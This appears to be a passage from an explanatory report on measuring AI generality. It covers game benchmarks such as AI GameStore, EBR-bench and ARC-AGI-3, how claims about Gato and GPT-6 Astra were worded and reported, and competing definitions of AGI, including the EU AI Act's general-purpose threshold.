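The human players were 106 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played ten randomly chosen games once, for two minutes each, so each game had about 11 players. The baseline for any single game is therefore rough. With 11 scores, a 93% interval for the median of the wider population runs from the third-lowest score to the third-highest. Much of this error averages out over 100 games.

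The models couldn't react in real time, so the harness paused the game after every second of play. Each model then received a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and its own notes, and chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. Two minutes of play took 120 of these steps, and often more than 20 minutes of real time.

Seven models played each game three times. The best model's geometric mean over all games was 8.5% of the human median, and the top six were too close together to rank. Few individual games had scores near that average. The models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games and 10–30% on most of the others, and they beat the median player on a few easy games. The calculation counts zeros as 1%, so a model that scored 26% in 65 games and nothing in the other 35 would average about 8.3%. The paper's abstract says that the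 best models got less than 10% of the human score on most games, which doesn't follow from the average.

Slow reactions explain little of the gap between the models and the human players. The models had to choose a whole second of key presses at a time, which could have lowered their scores in games that need precise timing. To test this, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little precise timing, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. The models averaged between 5.9% and 8.2% on these, about the same as on the full set. The harness may still have lowered their scores in other ways, because even in a puzzle a model had to choose five sets of key presses before it saw what the first one did.

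Three of the researchers also rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, including memory, planning and physical reasoning. The models scored lower on games that demand more abilities, and nearly all the games where they came close to human level rely heavily on one ability. The models averaged 15.5% on games that mainly test visual processing and 4.7% on games with no dominant ability.

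Ying and colleagues infer that models have trouble combining abilities. This is plausible, but games that require many abilities may also have more rules and more ways to fail. Dividing by the human score corrects only for difficulty that people experience too. A better test would add one demand to an existing game without changing anything else. The testing platform allows this. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat walks along a platform, and in a new variant the cat can leave the platform and chase the mouse. Two students proposed variants like this for 30 games, but the team didn't test the models on them.

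The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. The only later score in the paper is 12.5% on the ten public games, for Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding product Claude Code. Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9% on those games with the ordinary harness. Ying and colleagues take the difference as a sign of how much the harness matters, but the model changed as well. With only ten games, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2% to 17%, so there may have been no real improvement. The figure of 8.5% is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

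### Practice at one board game

Two minutes is too short to show whether a player gets better with practice. EBR-bench, the benchmark behind Epoch AI's July results, has models play the opening of Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness exploration game, ten times. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Almost everything in the game is text on cards, so poor vision isn't much of a handicap. The models get the rulebook but have to discover the objectives, and they can keep notes between playthroughs.

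The models failed to improve in July partly because of a mechanic called fatigue, which takes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so a careless player gets fewer rounds. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player choosing at random loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, got fewer than 8 rounds, and didn't learn to do better.

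The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes were only part of the problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

These findings went out of date within months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models since GPT-6 Astra have averaged above the median person and occasionally matched the best one. They have also begun to learn from repeated play. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result in a separate run of two. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with the longer run in one setting, and other leading models had gained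 two or three.

The "median person" in this comparison comes from a study that Epoch AI ran in July and August. The table compares the study's conditions with those of AI GameStore.

| | AI GameStore | EBR-bench |
|---|---|---|
| People | 106 Prolific participants | 15 people from the creators' networks, 2 of whom dropped out |
| Pay | not stated | $30 an hour, plus up to 50% for high scores |
| Attempts per game | 1 | up to 10, with the last 2 scored |
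| Time for people | 2 minutes per game | up to 60 hours |
| What people see | a moving picture | text, with some color and layout |
| What models see | screenshots, once per second of play | text |

The EBR-bench study matches the conditions for people and models much more closely, and its players had good reason to try hard. But 13 people willing to spend up to 60 hours on a board game are probably better at it than most, and some already knew the game. Beating their median is therefore more impressive than beating a typical person.

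A rule change makes Astra's score even harder to compare with the human scores. Astra's scores had jumped because it learned to exploit a card that avoids most of the trouble with fatigue and travel. The best human player had used it too. In September, Epoch AI banned the card, arguing that the benchmark should measure general learning, not the discovery of "one weird trick". Astra's published score comes from the game without the card, but the card was allowed when the people played. It's debatable whether the ban improves the test, since finding such a card is the kind of thing practice should teach. Epoch AI plans to run new models both with and without the ban, but its leaderboard shows only scores from the game without the card.

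Smaller choices in the test's design also affect scores. A player's score is the better of the last two playthroughs, which favors erratic players. Someone who always completes 8 objectives scores 8, while someone who completes either 4 or 12 with equal probability scores 10 on average. Memory settings had an even larger effect. When the harness summarized long conversations earlier, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. One objective is worth 4.8 points, so each change equals between two and three objectives, about as much as most models gained from practice.

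Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, praised the game's design in July but concluded that the setup kept models from showing how well they could learn. For example, the models left contradictions in their notes. The auditors suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

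### How quickly a player works out a new game

EBR-bench gives its players the rules. In an earlier paper, Ying and colleagues (2025) argue for testing how quickly a player can work out unstated rules. They call what the player learns a world model, an internal picture of how the game works that lets the player predict what an action will do. A final score can't show how quickly the player built this model, because a program that practised for billions of steps and a person who practised for ten minutes may get the same score.

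Ying and colleagues propose games in which some rules, object properties or goals are hidden at first or change during play. Testers would limit the number of attempts, vary the limit, and compare the learning curves of people and machines. They could also count how many attempts a system needs to reach the average human score, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. Watching how players explore would help explain the results. In one experiment the paper describes, people concentrated on the parts of a game that could reveal its rules, while a program related to DQN wandered almost everywhere.

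The paper describes this kind of learning with Bayes' rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(world model | observations) ∝ P(observations | world model) × P(world model)

The last term is what the player believed before starting, and it can matter as much as the ability to learn. Suppose a new game contains gold discs that either help or harm the player. An experienced gamer thinks the odds are 19 to 1 that they help, and a newcomer thinks the odds are even. Each time a player touches a disc, the result shifts that player's odds toward the truth by a factor of 4. If the discs help, the newcomer needs three touches to become at least as confident as the gamer was at the start. If they harm, the newcomer needs one touch to think harm is more likely than help, and the gamer needs three.

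A learning curve depends partly on whether the game's designer followed conventions the player knows. Ying and colleagues want games that average people find intuitive, so their tests would mostly reward players who share human expectations.

### The top 100 games in a store

Togelius and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system on the original commercial version of any of a store's top 100 games, with no earlier training. They would let the system practise for "only the same amount of playing time that a human would need", as quoted in Popular Science. *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from Togelius's university, NYU Tandon, puts this at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player.

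This would test long games and sustained learning, which AI GameStore leaves out. But the proposal is closer to a goal than a finished test. Skilled and average players may need very different amounts of time, and many games have no clear end. Popular Science mentions Red Dead Redemption, whose missions have definite results but whose larger aim is to live as a morally troubled outlaw. Pass or fail is also a crude result, since a system that failed only the five card games in a set of 100 would be far more general than one that failed 95 games. Copyright, incompatible software and games that don't wait for slow models are also serious practical obstacles, and are among the reasons Ying and colleagues rebuilt their games.

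Togelius and colleagues also write that when a language model plays a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure". That is no longer true in general, since GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. These games are small, turn-based puzzles, so success at them doesn't show that Astra could learn 100 commercial games in the time a person needs.

Popular Science reports that a learning program needs about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while people usually figure out new mechanics in under ten hours. These figures can't show how much faster people learn, because finishing a game is a different achievement from understanding its mechanics.

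### Do human games measure generality or likeness to people?

Togelius and colleagues call well-designed games "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". This tailoring is also the main objection to using games as tests. If designers make games for human eyes, hands and tastes, a high score may show only that a system resembles a person. People would do badly at a game designed for bats, and a very capable system that received its input as text could likewise fail at Angry Birds.

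Limits in vision and coordination seem to explain only part of the models' low scores. In AI GameStore, the models did no better at games that need little coordination, and they did best at games that mainly test vision. However, all the games require reading screenshots, and GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook a half-full tube for an empty one. Earthborne Rangers needs almost no vision or coordination, and the models of July 2026 still played far below the expert.

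Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, that does not require perception or motor control. A system would receive the rules of a strategy game in plain English only when play begins, and would fail if it broke any of them. If a system did well on this test but badly on store games, the likely causes would be perception, control or missing background knowledge, not an inability to follow new rules and plan. But people invented Gardner's games too, so the test would still favor games that suit human tastes.

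Some evidence suggests that AI GameStore measures more than resemblance to human players. Its ranking of the seven models correlates at 0.94 with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability. This evidence is weak because there are so few models and six of them nearly tied on the games.

Ying and colleagues largely accept the objection, because they want to measure "human-like general intelligence". They reply that human games cover the skills that life requires. They add in their 2025 paper that AI systems will have to learn from people and work with them, often in environments that people created.

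This is a good reason to use human games to test whether a system can adapt to human surroundings. It's also a reason to keep the word "human-like" in the claim. A system that reached 100% of the human median on AI GameStore would match typical players in their first two minutes with simple games. It could still be much better or much worse than people at games that no person would design.

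## How generality is worded in announcements, definitions and law

AI GameStore keeps the word "human-like" in its claim. Such qualifiers often disappear between a research paper and the headlines, which broadens the claim. Gato, a neural network that DeepMind presented in May 2022, is a good case to follow because its paper disclosed almost everything a careful reader would need to judge the claim.

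### What Gato did

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on text, captioned images and recordings of specialist programs at work. It uses one set of weights to play Atari games, stack blocks with a robot arm, caption pictures and chat.

In the main result, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the specialist program scores 100. Gato had trained on all of these tasks. By default, its prompt also included part of a successful run, which identified the task.

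The 604 tasks are less varied than their number suggests. They include 254 tasks in one 3D environment and 110 from four versions of one set of simulated movement exercises, together 60% of the total. Only 96 are conventional video games or puzzles. The table of control tasks adds up to 596, and the missing eight are probably the paper's eight text and image datasets, which have no expert score.

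Gato reached the average human score in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games. A network of the same design and size that trained only on Atari reached it in 44, so at that size Gato's breadth clearly weakened its play. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better, but they kept it small so it could control a robot in real time.

To test Gato on new tasks, its developers left four out of training: balancing a pole on a cart, a simulated assembly job, collecting apples in a 3D world, and Atari Boxing. Ideally, Gato would have been able to do each task after being prompted with a demonstration. But it could process only 1,024 tokens (small pieces of data) at a time, too few for a useful demonstration, and prompting brought no significant improvement in early trials on new tasks. The developers therefore fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations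 and compared it with versions that had narrower pre-training or none.

Pre-training on everything worked best for the pole and assembly tasks. For the apple task, pre-training on the same 3D environment was enough to come close to the maximum score. In Boxing, the only Atari game in the test, the network with no pre-training seemed to do better than all the others, so there was no sign of transfer.

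Transfer was much clearer with the real robot. In training, Gato had seen only red blocks stacked on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Stated in full, the main claim would be that Gato, after training on all 604 tasks, scores more than halfway from random play to a specialist program on about three quarters of them when prompted with part of a successful run. For unseen tasks, the paper supports only a claim of faster learning with fine-tuning, and only on some of them.

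### From a generalist to "human-level AI"

The paper's title calls Gato a generalist, much as the AlphaZero paper's title calls its algorithm general. Many people would expect a generalist to cope with an unfamiliar job, but the paper has the least evidence for that ability. The introduction also says that Gato can "outperform humans at playing Atari games", but does not mention that it scored below the average human in more than half of them.

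On May 14, Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the Gato team, wrote on Twitter: "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The thread, which The Next Web reprinted, lists problems that researchers still had to solve, including memory, speed and safety. He expected the solutions to produce future systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

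The blog post *Google: Quantumly Supreme in PR That Is* (2022) quotes a headline from The Independent, "Google's DeepMind Says It Is on Verge of Achieving Human-Level AI". The newspaper had attributed a personal opinion to the company and reported a forecast about larger models as news about the present one.

Some critics overstated their case too. Gato is one network, and the results with the pole and the robot show that training on some tasks helped it learn others, but The Next Web's writer compared it to a console that stores 600 games and called it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) more accurately concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. The Decoder's otherwise careful coverage wrongly said that Gato achieved "about 50 percent" of expert performance in over 450 tasks, when 50% was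 the minimum for inclusion in that count.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". The headline of Fried's (2026) report on the briefing, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also attributes this personal opinion to the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman left the decision to readers but added, "I think we're there."

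Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. But Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that "the company says" Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was close or already here.

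OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing whether a system meets this definition requires a broad sample of paid work and a comparison with the people who do it. The news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI's announcement gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations. The score tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include professional tests, such as AutomationBench (41.4%) and BenchCAD (95.9%), but compare Astra only with other models, so they can't show whether it meets the Charter's definition.

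The announcement gives Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening and mentions the harness only in a footnote. Its table makes the same mismatched comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol as many news reports did. The announcement also reports scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is more relevant to breadth because it combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. These scores don't refute Brockman's claim, since an index can miss a real advance in an ability that few of its tests measure, but they do suggest that Astra's progress was uneven.

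Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, replied on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that Astra looks like a genuine advance and welcomes its symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he denies that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves AGI. He calls the robustness of the ability to build such models "THE key question", and he suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

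Marcus calls this reply very tentative and offers no test results, but he does mention a useful kind of test. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten tasks. Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Because the two agreed on the tasks in advance, neither can change the standard after seeing a new model. However, ten tasks are a small sample, and two other people would have chosen different ones.

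Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Brockman and Walsh could both be right, because finding one would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability but not a claim under the Charter, which requires only "most" of the work that people pay for.

### How definitions treat breadth

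In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The definition does not specify which humans to compare against, what range of tasks to test, or under what conditions.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. On its benchmarks page, ARC Prize rejects economic definitions because developers can "buy" skill at particular jobs with enough training data. An employer who is happy with the work might not care how a system acquired its skill until the work changes, when skill acquired this way may not carry over.

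In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, which rate performance and breadth separately. Performance has levels from "emerging" to "superhuman", and "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. Breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaZero counts as superhuman but narrow, so a claim of generality cannot combine its strength with a chatbot's range. With only two categories for breadth, the scheme cannot distinguish degrees of breadth between one game and most mental tasks. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks a general system must perform and how many.

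Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided breadth more finely in 2025. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that forgot everything it learned could still score 90%, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability.

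In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework that also lists ten abilities, including learning, attention and social cognition. Google DeepMind proposes testing AI systems on each ability with held-out tasks and comparing their results with those of a representative sample of adults. This would answer Johnson's question about which humans, although someone would still have to choose the tasks.

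In the Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They conclude that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent artificial systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). For general intelligence, they require enough breadth and depth of ability, with people as the standard. No person is good at everything, so they see no reason to demand this of a machine. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with stronger associations.

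Chen and colleagues are right that perfection is too high a standard. But a person who can't play a particular game can usually learn it, and a list of a model's present abilities may not show whether it can do the same. In March 2026, a month after their comment appeared, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, though the test harness understated what models could do. The evidence that models had broad knowledge was then much stronger than the evidence that they could learn unfamiliar rules. Astra's results have since narrowed that gap.

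| Definition | Range of tasks | Level required | Gaps it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | economically valuable work | better than humans | up to almost half of that work |
| ARC Prize | any skill a person can acquire | as efficient a learner as a person | none |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | a wide range of non-physical tasks | median skilled adult | some, number not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten abilities | well-educated adult | none at a score of 100% |
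| Chen and colleagues | many fields | comparable to individual people | gaps like those people have |

### "Significant generality" in EU law

Legislators need a definition that companies can apply before they know every test result. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties, including technical documentation, on providers of general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An explanatory recital adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as meeting this definition.

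The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one below it can qualify if it can do an unusually wide range of tasks.

The guidelines list models trained only to play chess or video games as examples of models that are not general-purpose, even if they meet the condition on computing power. Such models also fail the output condition, because they produce moves instead of language or pictures. A network like NitroGen, trained on more than 1,000 games, would therefore probably not count as general-purpose in law, although its developers call it a generalist. This is reasonable for a law about models that other companies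 build into many products, but it means that the legal category can't settle arguments about how broad a model's game-playing ability is.

Gato shows how rough the indicators are. A common estimate of training operations multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For Gato this gives 6 × 1.18 billion × 524 billion, or about 3.7 × 10²¹, roughly a twenty-seventh of the threshold. Yet Gato exceeds the billion parameters mentioned in the recital, and it can chat. The case is hypothetical because DeepMind did not release Gato. Parameters and computing power are inputs to training. They help a regulator decide which companies have duties, but they aren't evidence that a model transfers what it learned.

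### What a report of breadth should state

Existing research has precedents for most of what a report on an AI system's breadth needs. The table lists nine items and fills them in for Gato.

| Item | Precedent | Gato |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the claim | Luo and colleagues' distinctions between retraining, multi-game play and unseen games | one trained system on its training tasks |
| Classes covered and omitted | the game features in OpenSpiel | video games, movement, robotics; no card games or negotiation |
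| How the tasks were drawn | Schaul and colleagues' random draws from a stated distribution | existing benchmarks with recordings of specialist programs |
| Contamination checks | GENSTRAT's newly generated games | four tasks held out; all others in training |
| Harness | ARC Prize's separate scores for two harnesses | part of a successful run in the prompt |
| Budgets | Machado and colleagues' rules for Atari | 63 million training episodes; 50 test runs per task |
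| Comparator | Toromanoff and colleagues' world records | specialist programs; average human play in Atari |
| Scores for each class | GENSTRAT's capability profiles | a chart by type of task |
| Failures | Burnell and colleagues' 2023 proposal in Science to publish results for every test item | about 150 tasks at or below half the specialist's level; no transfer to Boxing |

Reed and colleagues' paper supplied nearly all of the last column, but exaggerated headlines still followed. A long disclosure is not enough if the sentence people quote leaves out the limits. That sentence should include at least the strength of the claim, the class of tasks and the comparator. For Astra, it could have read, *With memory settings available to every customer, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden single-player puzzles, using fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.* This claim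 is still impressive, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim about most paid work.

### What such reporting costs

Several of the nine items take only a few words to report, because the developers already know the harness, the budgets and how they chose the tasks. Others require new experiments. ARC Prize lists a cost of $26,098 for Astra's best run on the Standard harness and $18,817 for its best run with the Provider Adapter. Testing with a second harness is a negligible expense for a company that trains a model on more than 100,000 graphics processors, but it could use up a university group's budget. Human comparisons and separate scores for each class cost even more, since each class needs enough games to give a reliable result.

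Publishing every game that a model failed can also spoil a test, because developers may train the next model on those games. Testers can instead describe the type of failure and release the games only when they retire the set. A small group that can't afford to test every class can make a narrower claim.

Commercial incentives are a harder problem. Walsh suggested to Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and a company in that position gains little from listing the classes of games it didn't test. Outside testers who publish the same items for every model would reduce reliance on developers' choices.

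A common protocol would reduce the work such testing takes. Elron Bandel and colleagues proposed one for general agents in 2026, along with software called Exgentic. Benchmarks usually have their own interfaces, so connecting five agents to six environments can take 30 separate pieces of software. With a shared protocol, each agent and each environment needs one connection, or 11 in all. Bandel and colleagues tested five agents in six environments this way and found that, with no tuning for any environment, the agents performed about as well as specialised ones.

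Their environments involve software and office-like tasks, so the result is not evidence about games, but the same approach would work for a set of games from different classes. A shared protocol is also a harness and can put some models at a disadvantage, as the Standard harness did on ARC-AGI-3. Testers could run each model twice, once with the common protocol and once with its developer's recommended settings, and publish both scores. Buyers could then see from the difference how much the result depends on software they may not have.
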